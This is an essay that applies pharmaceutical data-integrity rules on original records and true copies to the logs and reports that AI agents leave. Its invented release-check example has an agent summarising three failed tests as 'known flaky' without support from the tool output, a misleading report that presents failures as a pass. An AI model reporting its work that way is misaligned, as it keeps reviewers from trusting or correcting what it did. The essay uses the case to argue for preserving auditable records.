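# Original records and true copies: can an AI agent's paraphrase replace the output of its tools?

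## Laboratory records and the records an AI agent leaves

Firms that make, test or trial medicines have to keep records of that work, and medicines regulators specify what the records must contain and in what form they must be kept. This subject is called data integrity, and its central idea is the original record, roughly the first capture of a piece of information. A firm keeps either the original or a true copy, which is a copy verified to carry the same information. Even a good summary does not count as either.

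An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with software tools. It runs commands, queries databases or fetches web pages, and then writes an account of the results for a person to read. Each step can leave both the tool's output and the agent's restatement of it, and a busy reader may see only the restatement. The rules for laboratory records provide unusually precise terms for asking whether the restatement can ever replace the output.

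### Why inspectors need records

An inspector usually arrives long after the event. By then the batch has shipped, the sample has been discarded and the analyst may have left the firm, so the inspector works from records. *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives two purposes for its requirements: confidence in the quality and integrity of the data, and the ability to reconstruct activities. (GXP, or GxP, means the "good practice" rules for manufacturing, laboratory safety studies, clinical trials and related work.) National inspectorates align their methods through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Its *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) says that an inspection's effectiveness depends on how reliable the evidence is,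 so inspectors must be able to depend fully on the accuracy and completeness of what a firm shows them.

In the United States, a record-keeping failure can make a drug unlawful even if nothing is chemically wrong with it. The Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) quotes the statute, under which a drug is adulterated if the methods or controls used to manufacture it fall short of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). The agency also reported that its inspectors were finding data integrity violations increasingly often, and that these had led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees.

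Integrity is narrower than quality, and MHRA warns that the controls that protect integrity do not necessarily guarantee quality. If a badly calibrated balance gives a wrong weight, a firm can keep a flawless record of it. The record is still useful, because someone who later suspects the balance can trace which results it affected.

Regulators also expect more care over some data than others. PIC/S distinguishes data criticality, which is how much the data affect a decision about the product, from data risk, which is how easily someone could alter, lose or falsify the data and how likely anyone is to notice. Data used to decide whether to release a batch normally matter more than warehouse cleaning records. For a tablet, the measured amount of active ingredient generally matters more than friability, the tendency to crumble. MHRA likewise expects effort in proportion to the harm a failure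 could do to a patient or the environment, and does not expect firms to make routine forensic checks of their data.

### ALCOA+, metadata and audit trails

Regulators summarize what they require of data in the acronym ALCOA+. "ALCOA" covers the first five attributes below, and the "+" adds the other four. MHRA uses the shorter form and says its expectations are the same under either.

| Attribute | What it asks of a record |
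|---|---|
| Attributable | It shows which person, or which instrument, produced the data |
| Legible | People can read it, and it is permanent |
| Contemporaneous | It dates from the time of the activity, not from a later write-up |
| Original | It is the original record or a verified true copy |
| Accurate | It is correct |
| Complete | The whole set of data is there |
| Consistent | Its parts agree with one another |
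| Enduring | It lasts for the whole life of the data |
| Available | A reviewer or inspector can readily get at it |

The planned European rules on documentation may add a tenth attribute, "traceable", under the name ALCOA++ (Elhauge, 2026, *Changes and Additions in the New Eudralex vol. 4, Chapter 4*).

Several of these attributes depend on metadata, the data that give other data their meaning. MHRA illustrates this with the figure "3.5". With one set of metadata, it is 3.5 mg of sodium chloride from batch 1234, signed by J Smith on 1 July 2014. With another, it is a 3.5 mg result for trial subject A123, from sample X789, taken at 14:56 on 30 June 2014 and analysed by J Smith the next day. FDA's example is the number "23", which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". FDA also lists the time of acquisition, the user, the instrument, and the identity and status of the material as possible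 metadata. MHRA treats metadata as an integral part of the original record, so a firm that keeps only the number has not kept the original record.

An audit trail is one kind of metadata. FDA defines it as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record that lets a reader reconstruct how another record was created, modified or deleted. FDA's example is a run of high-performance liquid chromatography, a technique that separates a mixture and plots its components as peaks. The audit trail should include the user's name, the date and time of the run, the integration parameters (the settings the software uses to measure the peaks) and details of any reprocessing. The firm should also document why it reprocessed the data.

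Suppose an analyst measures the same peaks three times under different settings and reports the third result. The reported figure does not show whether the first two settings were mistakes or the analyst was trying different settings to get a pass. Only the audit trail shows that there were three attempts. MHRA wants repeated processing of this kind to be visible for that reason, and it describes the content of a trail as the "who, what, when and why" of each action. A later entry must not obscure or overwrite the original, and ordinary users should not be able to amend the trail or switch it off.

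### The regulators' documents and their legal weight

None of the three documents introduced so far is a law. FDA's questions and answers, issued in December 2018, do not bind the agency or the public, and the word "should" in them indicates a recommendation. A firm may use another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. But the advice is based on binding regulations, including section 211.180 of the federal drug manufacturing rules, which requires firms to keep records as originals, true copies or other accurate reproductions.

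MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (March 2018) covers all of GxP but not medical devices. The agency describes it as its interpretation of existing requirements and as the minimum expectation for compliance, and it invites firms that work differently to get in touch. For laboratory safety studies, MHRA says on the guidance's web page that an advisory document the OECD released in September 2021 takes precedence.

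The PIC/S guide, numbered PI 041-1, came into force on 1 July 2021. It is written primarily for inspectors of manufacturing and distribution sites and is "not mandatory or enforceable under law". An inspector who finds a deficiency should instead cite national legislation or the PIC/S guides to good manufacturing and distribution practice. All three texts therefore affect firms indirectly: a firm can use them to understand how an inspector is likely to read the rules that do bind it.

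Clinical trials have their own standard, ICH E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body in which regulators agree common technical requirements for medicines. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) contains the version that ICH consolidated on 16 June 2026. Its principles and first annex took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. The second annex, which covers topics including real-world data and remote data collection, takes effect there on 15 January 2027. The guideline applies to interventional trials whose results a company intends to submit to regulators, and it is meant to let regulators in one ICH country or region accept data from another. It also allows other approaches if the people running the trial can justify them.

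The fifth document, PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, is a draft. EU inspectors and PIC/S wrote it to replace the documentation chapter in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice and to reflect changes in regulation and manufacturing. The guide appears in the European Commission's *EudraLex Volume 4*, as guidance for interpreting the underlying directives, and the documentation chapter listed there dates from January 2011. Public consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. It also covered a revised Annex 11 on computerised systems and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence.

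The draft of Chapter 4 does not appear to have become final. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April 2026 conference that the inspectors had finished reviewing the comments on it, but gave no publication date. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of handing a final text to the European Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026, in parallel with the two annexes. Bhandari was still calling Annex 22 a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. Some commentators, such as Elhauge in July 2026, have written as if the new chapter already applied, but the 2011 text most likely remains in force. The draft is therefore better evidence of what European inspectors intend to require than of what they can require today.

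### From the laboratory to the agent

These rules bind regulated firms. They don't bind a software company whose agent inspects a web service, so applying them to agents in general is an analogy. They overlap with AI use when a medicines manufacturer uses it. The draft Chapter 4 from PIC/S and the EU inspectors would make that manufacturer accountable for the integrity of any record or raw data it produces or processes with AI.

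The analogy has much in its favour. The reader of an agent's report did not see the run, much as an inspector did not see the laboratory work, and has to rely on the records it left. PIC/S also says that the risk of data failure is higher for complex or inconsistent processes with open-ended and subjective outcomes, a description that fits many agent runs.

The comparison also has limits. No inspector can demand an agent's files, and a software team can often repeat a test at almost no cost, but nobody can repeat a necropsy. MHRA uses necropsy as one example of work that a person may be unable to do and record at the same time. In such cases it allows a second person, a scribe, to keep the record. The scribe must write during the work, and the record must identify both people. The person who did the work should countersign wherever possible. An agent that reports on its tools looks a little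 like a scribe, but a scribe is used when there would otherwise be no adequate record, and a tool already produces its own text.

A language model produces text and cannot by itself run a test or open a web page. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does those things. At the start of a run, the harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model then writes a tool call, which is short structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as a command for the operating system. The harness parses the call, runs the command and collects the printed output, any error messages and usually the exit code, a number the program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure.

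The harness adds this output, as text, to the model's input for the next step. If that step is another tool call, the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times in a long task. When the model writes a message without a tool call, the run normally ends, and that message is the report.

In this basic cycle, the model generates the report with the tool output among its inputs, and no step copies the output into the report. If the number 412 appears there, the model generated it by the same process as the words around it. The harness handles the returned text directly, and it can store the instructions, model text, calls and outputs in sequence as a transcript. Whether it does so, in what form and for how long depends on the people who built and configured it.

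### An example: the release check

In an invented example, a team asks an agent whether a web service is ready for release, and the agent makes three tool calls.

- (a) The test command returns 412 passed, 3 failed, 9 skipped, with exit code 1.
- (b) A query returns 1,000 response times, of which 980 are 100 milliseconds (ms) and 20 are 5,000 ms.
- (c) A page on a supplier's website gives the support period for a library, a package of outside code that the service uses. Support runs until 31 March 2027 for customers who pay for extended support.

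The agent reports, "Tests pass apart from three known flaky ones, responses average 198 ms, and the library is supported until March 2027." A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others while the code stays the same.

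## What makes a record the original

Regulators' definitions agree that the original record includes the first capture of a piece of information, which is when a person first wrote it down or a machine first printed or stored it. They differ over what else the original record includes. This difference matters for an agent run because software may capture one event several times within a second, in versions that do not match.

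### The definitions compared

Section 58.3(k) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is binding in the United States, defines "raw data" for laboratory safety studies.

| Text | Term | What the term covers |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA, section 6.2 | Raw data | The first capture of information, on paper or electronically, which must permit full reconstruction of the activity |
| MHRA, section 6.11.1 | Original record | The first or source capture, plus all later data that a full reconstruction requires |
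| PIC/S, section 7.5 | Original record | The first capture of information, on paper or electronically |
| ICH E6(R3), from EMA | Source records | Original documents or data with their relevant metadata, or certified copies of them |
| 21 CFR 58.3(k) | Raw data | Worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies, that result from original observations and are necessary to reconstruct and evaluate the study report |
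| Draft Chapter 4, from PIC/S | Raw data | At least all data on which quality decisions rest |

MHRA describes raw data as the original record, but its entries for the two terms have different limits. In a chromatography run, the detector's signal file is the first capture. The analyst may choose the integration settings an hour later, so they are not part of that capture, but they are needed to get from the signal to the reported figure. The wider entry clearly includes them. MHRA probably did not intend two standards, since the narrower entry also requires full reconstruction. But a firm that followed only the phrase "first-capture" would keep too little to reconstruct the result.

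PIC/S adopted MHRA's short wording and put the rest of the requirement under a different attribute, "complete", which covers all information critical to recreating an event. The level of detail required depends on how critical the information is. A firm that follows PIC/S should therefore end up with much the same files as one that follows MHRA's wider entry.

The definitions also differ on copies. MHRA lets a firm keep a true copy in place of the original but still calls it a copy. The ICH term "source records" includes certified copies, and the American term "raw data" includes exact copies. Someone who receives a "source record" from a clinical trial therefore can't tell from the name whether it is the first capture. No definition in the table includes a restatement in new words.

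Chapter 4 defines raw data by what people did with them, while the other definitions depend mainly on where the data came from. Suppose a laboratory averages three measurements and releases a batch based on the average. The average is calculated and isn't the first capture of any measurement, but the firm should define it as raw data because it was used to make a quality decision. The three measurements are still raw data too, since the same passage of the PIC/S draft says that records include the raw data used to generate other records.

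This rule was already in the 2011 chapter, which contains the same sentence and also leaves firms to define which of their electronic data are raw data, subject to that minimum. However, a trade commentary on the draft, *EMA: Chapter 4 - new Requirements for GMP Documentation?*, said that manufacturing rules had not yet clearly defined raw data and predicted that the new glossary entry would cause discussion.

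### Printouts, files and scraps of paper

The simplest case regulators discuss is a laboratory balance that prints each weight on a slip of paper and stores nothing. MHRA, PIC/S and FDA all accept the slip as the original. PIC/S explains that such equipment gives people little opportunity to influence how the data appear, for instance by reprocessing them or changing a time stamp. The slip may lack context, so the person who did the weighing should sign and date it, add details such as the sample ID and batch number, and attach it to the batch or testing records. If the slip is on thermal paper, which fades, the firm should also make a signed and dated true copy.

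An infrared spectrometer, which measures how a material absorbs infrared light, can produce a printout, but it also stores a spectral file that an analyst can reprocess. FDA does not accept the printout in place of that file. A printout that shows only part of the spectrum could leave out the part where a contaminant appears. Whether a printout is the original therefore depends on whether the machine holds an earlier and fuller record.

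*GxP Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance for Industry* (MHRA, 2016), a draft that was later withdrawn, arranged equipment along a spectrum from simple machines to complex computer systems to illustrate how relevant a printout is as original data. Equipment that stores results but overwrites the oldest when its memory is full lies in between. In its 2018 guidance, MHRA expects firms to review that memory periodically, reconcile it with the paper records where necessary, and extract the electronic data if the equipment allows it.

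In its answer to question 12, FDA says it is unacceptable for an analyst to read a weight from a display, jot it on scrap paper, copy it into the official notebook and throw the scrap away. The notebook is bound, permanent and official, but the jotting came first. If the analyst wrote 10.13 on the scrap and 10.31 in the notebook, nobody can discover the mistake once the scrap is gone.

PIC/S calls such scraps "temporary original records" and wants firms to prohibit them, partly because no procedure requires anyone to keep them. MHRA wants the official record to be within reach where the work happens, so that nobody needs to make informal notes first.

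On a computer, a result may exist only in temporary memory until someone saves it, and MHRA notes that the audit trail does not capture the user, date and time until then. Before the save, a person could lose or change the result without leaving a trace. MHRA therefore wants this interval to be short, and wants systems to require a save before they prompt the user to make changes. FDA says a laboratory should save chromatographic data after each step or injection, rather than at the end of the whole set, and the audit trail should include injections that the analyst aborted.

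"First capture" applies to each attempt separately. If a laboratory repeats a test, each result has its own original, and a later pass does not replace an earlier failure. Even when an investigation finds a sound scientific reason to invalidate a result, FDA expects the full batch record to contain both the invalidated data and the investigation report.

In all of these cases, an instrument displayed, printed or stored a number, but sometimes no instrument captures the result. In a manual titration, an analyst adds one solution to another until the colour changes, then notes the volume. In environmental monitoring, an analyst looks at a culture plate and judges what has grown on it. The analyst's written observation is the original in these cases because it is the first record of the information.

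Regulators accept such records but add safeguards. For colony counts, FDA describes a written record made at the time and reviewed by a second person. MHRA asks firms to assess the risk and, depending on how critical the data are, to consider a second check at the time or another way of capturing the result. PIC/S suggests photographs, which let a later reviewer recount the colonies; if the only record is the note "14 colonies", the reviewer can check just the signature and date. Even when a photograph exists, the written count remains the original record of what the analyst judged.

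### First capture in an agent run

In the release check, at least four things might claim to be the original.

- The state of the outside system: the code under test, the rows in the database, the supplier's page as it stood on the server.
- The returned bytes: exactly what the command, query or web request sent back to the harness.
- The shown text: what the harness then placed in the model's input.
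- The agent's sentence in the report.

The regulators' definitions do not mention these four things, so the answer depends on an argument from the laboratory cases.

The records describe the state of the outside system, just as a weighing record describes the powder on the balance. That state is not yet a record of the run, and it may change. If the supplier edited the support page tomorrow, nobody could recover from the live page what the agent's request returned today.

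The outside system may contain records of its own, so a team has to say what each record is the original of. The 1,000 response times, for example, were already in a database when the agent queried it. If someone asks how quickly the service responded to its users, the database is the original and the query result is an extract from it. The ICH guideline published by EMA allows for a similar arrangement in clinical trials, where the originator of data may be a computer system, such as electronic health records from which the trial extracts data. But if someone asks what the agent's query returned, the database may no longer show it, because other software may have added or deleted rows since.

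The same distinction applies to the test command. Some test programs print a short summary and also write the result of every test to a file. That file, like the spectrometer's, is the better record of how the tests went, although the summary, like the printout, is still what the command returned to the harness. If the program stores nothing, the printed output is like the balance slip and needs similar additions, such as the exact command, the time, the code version and the exit code.

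The returned bytes, including any error messages, are the first capture of the tool's answer on the agent's side, and everything later derives from them. PIC/S lets a firm keep less than the full set of non-critical metadata, such as system error logs, if it can justify doing so. That allowance fits poorly here, since an error message from a failed command is usually the main content of the answer rather than metadata about it.

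The timing rules also apply to agents. A harness that holds every output in memory and writes the transcript at the end resembles a laboratory that saves its data only after the last injection. If the run crashes, the outputs are lost. A harness that saves each output on arrival preserves the originals even if the agent never finishes, which matters because an abandoned run may be the one somebody most wants to examine.

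The text the model sees can differ from the bytes the tool returned, because a harness may shorten a long output before passing it on. Suppose the test command returned 9,000 lines, with the names of the three failing tests in the middle, and the harness passed on only the beginning and the end. The agent would then have reported "three known flaky ones" without seeing their names in that output.

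A reviewer who has only the returned bytes will find the three names and may reasonably conclude that the agent saw them and recognised the tests. A reviewer who has only the shown text can see that the agent was shown no names, but can't tell whether the test program failed to print them or the harness removed them. A reviewer who has both can tell that the program printed the names, the harness cut them, and the agent described as "known" three tests that it could not identify from this output.

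A full reconstruction therefore needs both the returned bytes, which show what the tool returned, and the shown text, which is what the agent had to go on. A team that read "first capture" narrowly could stop at the returned bytes, but MHRA's wider entry also covers the shown text, as later data that a reconstruction requires. The PIC/S attribute "contemporaneous" supports the same conclusion, because it means that records should document what someone decided and why, including what influenced the decision at that time.

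For that purpose, the text shown has to be the model's whole input, not just the latest tool output. The word "flaky" appears in none of the three outputs in the release check. It might have come from the team's instructions or a project file the agent had read earlier, or the model might have generated it with no support. A reviewer needs the full input to find out which. Even then, the reviewer learns only what information was available to the model, not which parts affected the answer, so PIC/S's standard can be only partly met.

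Storing both the bytes a tool returned and the text the agent was shown would often be wasteful. If the harness passed the output on unchanged, one file can serve as both, provided the team can establish that nothing changed. If the harness shortened the output by a fixed rule, the team could keep the returned bytes and the rule, and recompute the shown text when someone needs it. That works only while the same version of the harness still runs with the same settings. It may not work at all if a language model wrote the shortened version, since a second attempt may be worded differently. Saving the shown text as well will usually be simpler and safer.

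An agent's sentence about a tool's answer cannot be the first capture of that answer, because the answer already exists in at least one recorded form when the model generates the sentence. The sentence can still easily look like the official record, because the report is short, readable and addressed to someone, while tool output is often long and untidy and may sit in a temporary file. A notebook and a scrap of paper differ in much the same way, and FDA forbids an analyst to copy a figure from the scrap into the notebook and then discard the scrap. A team that keeps the report and lets the output disappear is doing the same thing. The agent's version is arguably worse, because the analyst at least set out to copy the figure exactly, whereas the model generates a new description.

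### When the agent's own text is an original

An agent's text can be an original record if it was the first capture of something. The ICH guideline from EMA accepts a machine or computer system as the originator of data, and PIC/S asks only that people can identify the individual or computerised system that performed a task.

Tool calls are original records because the text the model writes is the first record of what the agent requested. If a query covered the wrong week, a reviewer can see the mistake in the call, but the returned numbers may look normal.

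A plan is also an original record if the agent wrote it before doing the work. Suppose the agent starts by writing "run the full test suite, then repeat any failures", but never repeats them. That text is the original record of the plan, while a description of the plan in the final report is a later account that might leave out the skipped step. Similarly, if the agent writes during the run that it will not repeat the failed tests because they are unrelated to the release, that text is the original record of its stated decision and reason.

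The text an agent writes when it makes a decision records its stated reason, which may not match the process that led the model to its next step. Human notes have this weakness too, but a colleague can later ask the analyst what they remember. An agent asked a week later will generate a new explanation, perhaps without any record of the run in its input. The original text is therefore worth keeping, even though it is imperfect evidence of the decision's cause.

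The final report is the original record of what the agent told the team. If the team releases the service because of it, the report would also be raw data under the Chapter 4 criterion, since a quality decision was based on it. The team would still have to keep the tool outputs along with the report, because the sentence in the PIC/S draft sets a minimum for what counts as raw data and doesn't permit anyone to discard the data from which a report came.

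Judgements of images come closest to the colony count. Suppose the agent also receives a screenshot of the service's start page and writes, "The banner covers the log-in button." No program has measured the overlap and no person has looked at the page, so the agent's sentence is the first capture of that judgement. If the team deletes the sentence, asking the model to look again will produce a second judgement but will not recover the first.

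The case for keeping only the written sentence is weaker for an agent than for a laboratory. A culture plate does not last, so a written count may be all that survives, but a screenshot is already a file that a team can easily keep unchanged. The agent's sentence is therefore like a colony count for which a photograph exists, and a later reviewer should have both the judgement and the image.

The laboratory's second check is harder to reproduce. PIC/S wants independent people to witness or review critical process steps, but a second run of the same model on the same screenshot may repeat the first error. A person could look instead, or a short program could compare the positions of the banner and the button. The program would be the kind of alternative capture that MHRA asks firms to consider for manual observations. Its output would be the first capture of the measured overlap, and the agent's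 sentence would remain the original record of the agent's own reading.

The original record of a judgement can be wrong, like the weight from the badly calibrated balance. If the analyst wrote "14" when there were 19 colonies on the plate, the note would still be the original record of the analyst's count. Likewise, the agent's sentence about the banner is the original record of the agent's judgement, not of the page it judged.

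A single phrase can also contain both restatement and judgement. In "three known flaky ones", the word "three" restates a number the test command had already returned, so its original is the tool output. "Known flaky" is a classification, and unless it came from the agent's input, the report may be the first place it appears. A reader who has only the report cannot tell which words restate tool output and which are the agent's judgement.

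## What a true copy must preserve

An agent's paraphrase of a tool's output is not the first capture of that output, but it could replace the original if it were a true copy. To count as a true copy, a record must satisfy all four parts of MHRA's definition.

- Copy: the record is a copy of the original, in any medium.
- Verification: a person has verified it with a dated signature, or a validated process produced it.
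- Information: it has the same information as the original.
- Context: that information includes the data that describe the original's context, content and structure.

FDA and PIC/S define true copies in other words. The differences mostly concern how closely the copy has to match.

### The same information in another form

MHRA lets a firm store a true copy in a different electronic file format if the copy keeps the metadata and audit trail that a reader needs to understand the data fully and reconstruct their history. FDA requires a true copy to preserve the "content and meaning" of the original, including the metadata needed to reconstruct the activity and the original's static or dynamic nature. A static printout therefore cannot be a true copy of a file that a reviewer could reprocess.

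The PIC/S draft of Chapter 4 sounds stricter, because it defines a true copy as an "exact copy" that preserves the content, meaning and attributes of the original. "Exact" probably still allows a copy to differ from the original in its bytes or ink marks, as a scan of a paper record does, because the draft tells firms to make true copies when the original medium will not last, which often means moving the record to a different medium. "Attributes" most likely means metadata, since the draft's glossary describes metadata as data about the attributes of other data.

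The guide now in force (PIC/S, 2021) is similarly ambiguous. It tells inspectors to check that true copies are "identical" to the originals, but adds "complete and accurate" in brackets, apparently as an explanation.

A copy can match every character and still lose the meaning. For example, a British laboratory's file might give a test date as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and someone might copy it to a system whose American users read it as March 4. Writing "3 April 2026" in the copy would match fewer characters but preserve the date. MHRA lists date formats and layout among the things a copy should include before anyone certifies it. It also warns that firms often underestimate how hard it is to keep the full meaning of records when they move data between systems.

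A true copy has the same information as the original, so it contains no additions or corrections. If a weighing slip has the wrong batch number, the true copy must have the same wrong number. Someone who notices the error can record the correction separately, with a date and a reason. A copy that has the corrected number with no note of the change hides the error from later reviewers.

### Context, content and structure

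A true copy must preserve the context of each measurement as well as its value. In the release check, 20 of the 1,000 response times were far slower than the rest. Suppose the original record also gave the time of each request, and a copy keeps only the response times, sorted from smallest to largest. The average is still 198 ms, but a reader can no longer tell whether the 20 slow responses all came within one minute, which would suggest a brief outage, or were scattered over a week.

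MHRA's phrase "context, content, and structure" matches the wording of E6(R2), the version of ICH's clinical trial standard that was current at the time. ICH had adopted it in November 2016, about sixteen months before MHRA issued its guidance. The current version, E6(R3), defines a certified copy in nearly the same way, but replaces "data that describe the context, content, and structure" with "relevant metadata, where applicable". ACRP's *Certified Copy*, a glossary page from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, gives both definitions.

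This appears to be a weaker requirement. The older wording had no exceptions, whereas under E6(R3) someone has to decide which metadata are relevant, and an inspector may later disagree. The change fits the rest of the guideline, which in EMA's published version encourages a proportionate, risk-based approach. It also suits records such as a handwritten note, which may have no metadata beyond what is on the page.

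The practical difference is probably small. ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) notes that source records under E6(R3) include their relevant metadata, so a copy with the same information has to include the metadata too. Structure is still covered, at least if "metadata" has the meaning MHRA gives it, which includes the structure of data and the relationships between them.

Either wording would cover the necessary details of the test output in the release check, such as the command and the exit code. The colour codes that show the word "failed" in red are more debatable, and a team could probably justify leaving them out.

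The exit code is easy to lose because the program returns it separately from the printed text, and a harness may save only the text. FDA wants firms to preserve the relationship between data and metadata in a secure and traceable way, so if a team keeps outputs in one file and exit codes in another, both need an identifier that shows which output goes with which code.

A file's own properties are a poor substitute for metadata about the data inside it. MHRA Inspectorate's *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) describes flat files as individual files that may not carry all their metadata. A firm may know who created such a file and when, but not how, when or by whom the data inside it were created, processed or amended. The inspectorate also considers flat files easier to manipulate or delete without detection. Similarly, the date on a text file of test output shows when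 someone last saved it, which could be several days and several edits after the test.

### Two ways to verify a copy

For paper records, PIC/S describes how an employee can certify a true copy by signature. The employee obtains the original, photocopies it without losing any information, verifies that the copy is authentic, and signs and dates it as a true copy. The signature is evidence only because the employee first compared the copy with the original. If the employee signs photocopies without looking at the originals, the paperwork looks the same, but nobody has verified the copies.

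E6(R3), as quoted in ACRP's *Signature*, defines a signature as a unique mark, symbol or entry that shows an expression of will and allows others to authenticate the signer. MHRA expects an electronic signature to display the signer's name and title, the date, and the meaning of the signature, such as "verified" or "approved". It does not accept a pasted image of a signature. The draft Chapter 4 also requires the signer to be qualified and authorised for the task.

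The line "checked against the test output" at the end of an agent's report would not meet these standards. It comes from the same process as the rest of the report, and it doesn't identify a person who made the comparison and can answer for it. If the transcript shows that the agent ran a comparison program, the program's output would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't be a dated signature.

The other route is a validated process. FDA's guidance cites an ICH definition of validation as assurance that a specific process will consistently produce a result that meets acceptance criteria set in advance. A team might validate a harness that saves tool output as follows.

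1. The team writes down what each saved copy must contain and what counts as a failure.
2. It collects test cases, including awkward ones such as an empty output, 9,000 lines of text, accented letters and a command that crashes halfway through.
3. It saves each case, compares the copy with the original, and keeps the results.
4. It records the limits of the testing, such as the software version, the settings and the largest output it tried.
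5. It then uses the process within those limits without comparing every copy, and tests again after any change that could affect the result.

FDA says that the amount of testing should depend on the risk and that testing should address how the firm actually uses the system. Its example is a manufacturing execution system, which is software that manages production. A firm can show that the software meets its specifications and still not know whether a particular production record it generates contains the right calculations.

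A team could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose the team thoroughly tests the storage program, which saves exactly what it receives, but the harness shortens long outputs before passing them on. The stored files for those outputs will be exact copies of the shortened text. To catch this, the team has to test the whole path, from the tool returning its output to the file a reviewer opens.

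A signature is evidence that one particular copy is good, and its strength depends on how carefully the signer checked that copy. Validation tests the system on a set of cases, from which the team infers that later copies will be equally good. MHRA cautions that validating a system may reduce the risk to data integrity but does not eliminate it. It is particularly concerned about cases where people influence what the system records, reports or retains, because a firm that relies on the system's validated status may check too little.

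Signatures are impractical for most agent work because a long run can include hundreds of tool calls, and nobody will compare 9,000 lines by eye for each one. Ordinary file-saving software is a good candidate for validation because it should do the same thing every time, given the same input and settings. It is much more doubtful that a language model could ever qualify as a validated copying process.

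### Labels, PDFs and retyped figures

Whether a firm must keep the original depends on why it made the copy. If the copy is for a client or another site, PIC/S expects the owner of the record to keep the original for the full retention period. If the copy is for storage, it may be able to replace the original. MHRA allows this only under a documented system for verifying the copy and recording its integrity, and asks firms to consider the risk of destroying originals. FDA's backup rule requires secure true copies, and FDA does not count temporary backups, such as those a firm keeps in case a computer crashes.

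PIC/S also expects a true copy to be clearly marked as a copy. A stamp is enough on paper, but adding the words "true copy" to a digital file changes its contents. The label therefore has to go somewhere else, perhaps in an index that lists each file, its source and the time of copying. A perfect digital copy looks the same as the original, so if the two files later differ, the team needs the label to tell which one came from the other.

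The PIC/S guide says that firms should prohibit PDF versions of electronic data where metadata could be lost. A PDF of a spreadsheet, for example, may show the calculated yield but not the formula behind it. However, the guide allows a site that receives true copies to manage them as PDFs. It also allows a firm to keep electronic raw data as PDFs if the firm can justify a static record. The firm must then retain all the accompanying metadata, settings and processing runs and have a documented way to verify the result, and PIC/S expects this approach to be onerous.

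MHRA similarly says that if a firm makes a PDF of an electronically signed document, the signature's metadata should stay with it. An agent that reads web pages would make the equivalent mistake if it saved the supplier's support page as a PDF without the address or the time of the request. A reviewer could still read the sentence about extended support, but could not tell whether the page was current or an old version from a search engine's archive.

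When a person retypes data, MHRA wants a second person or a validated system to verify the transcription. This rule is relevant even to an agent's report that contains only figures, because the model generates each figure rather than pasting it from the output. A cautious team would therefore treat a figure such as 412 like a retyped one and have a program or a second person compare it with the output. That check would confirm one number, but the report still wouldn't be a true copy because most of the output would be missing.

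### What a hash proves

Software can compare two files without anyone reading them by computing a hash of each. A hash function calculates a short value of fixed length from the bytes of a file of any size. Anyone who runs the same function on the same bytes gets the same value. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or roughly 10⁷⁷.

Two files with different hashes are certainly different, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. A match can't give complete certainty because there are more possible files than hash values, so some different files must share a value. For SHA-256, the chance that two given different files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has publicly produced such a pair on purpose. Older functions are weaker. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an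 MD5 match is poor evidence if someone had a reason to cheat.

A team can use a hash to check every copy it makes. The harness hashes the output on arrival, saves it to a file, reads the file back and hashes it again. A match shows that the saved bytes are the ones that arrived. A later match shows that they haven't changed since, provided that nobody could have replaced the stored hash along with the file. MHRA's definition recognises only a dated signature and a validated process as ways to verify a copy, so the comparison would have to be part of a validated process. It would strengthen that process, because the team would no longer rely only on tests from months ago.

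A matching hash shows only that the bytes have not changed since the hash was computed. It does not show that they were correct or complete. If a bug in the test program counted failures as passes, the hash of its output would still match. The hash would also match if the harness had cut the output from 9,000 lines to 20 before computing it. An agent's paraphrase can be hashed too, but a match would show only that nobody had edited the paraphrase.

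Identical bytes guarantee identical content, but two files can have the same content with different bytes. For example, Windows programs often end each line of text with two invisible characters, while Linux programs use one. Converting a file from one convention to the other changes every line, and therefore the hash, but a reader sees the same text. Similarly, a program can rewrite test results as a structured file with separate fields for each test's name, result and duration. The new file's bytes will be quite different from the original's, even if it keeps every fact.

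When a legitimate conversion changes the hash, the team needs another way to compare the versions. A program could read both, match up the tests and compare them field by field. This is worth doing because conversion errors can be hard to see. For example, some software stores every number in a common 64-bit format that can't represent all large whole numbers. It changes the identifier 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, and the file still looks normal.

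Identical bytes don't supply the missing context either. Suppose the tests run on Monday and again on Thursday, after a change to the code, and print the same text both times, so the two files have the same hash. If the team has kept only the text, nobody can tell which file came from which day, or whether Thursday's command left out a group of slow tests. To meet the context requirement, each file also needs the command, the time and the exit code.

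### Five versions of one test result

All four requirements apply to the test output from the release check. Suppose again that the command printed 9,000 lines, with the names of the failing tests in the middle and the totals on the last line. The team has validated the program that saves outputs and a second program that converts them to a structured file. Nobody has compared the other versions with the original or signed them.

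| Version | Copy | Verification | Information | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte copy with the command, time, code version and exit code | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Re-encoded structured file | Met | Met | Met if the converter keeps every result and message | Met if the converter also keeps the command, time, code version and exit code |
| Screenshot of the terminal | Met for the visible part | Failed | Failed: it shows one screenful of 9,000 lines | Failed: it does not show the exit code |
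| Last 20 lines only | Met for those lines | Failed | Failed: the names of the failing tests are missing | Failed: no command, time or exit code |
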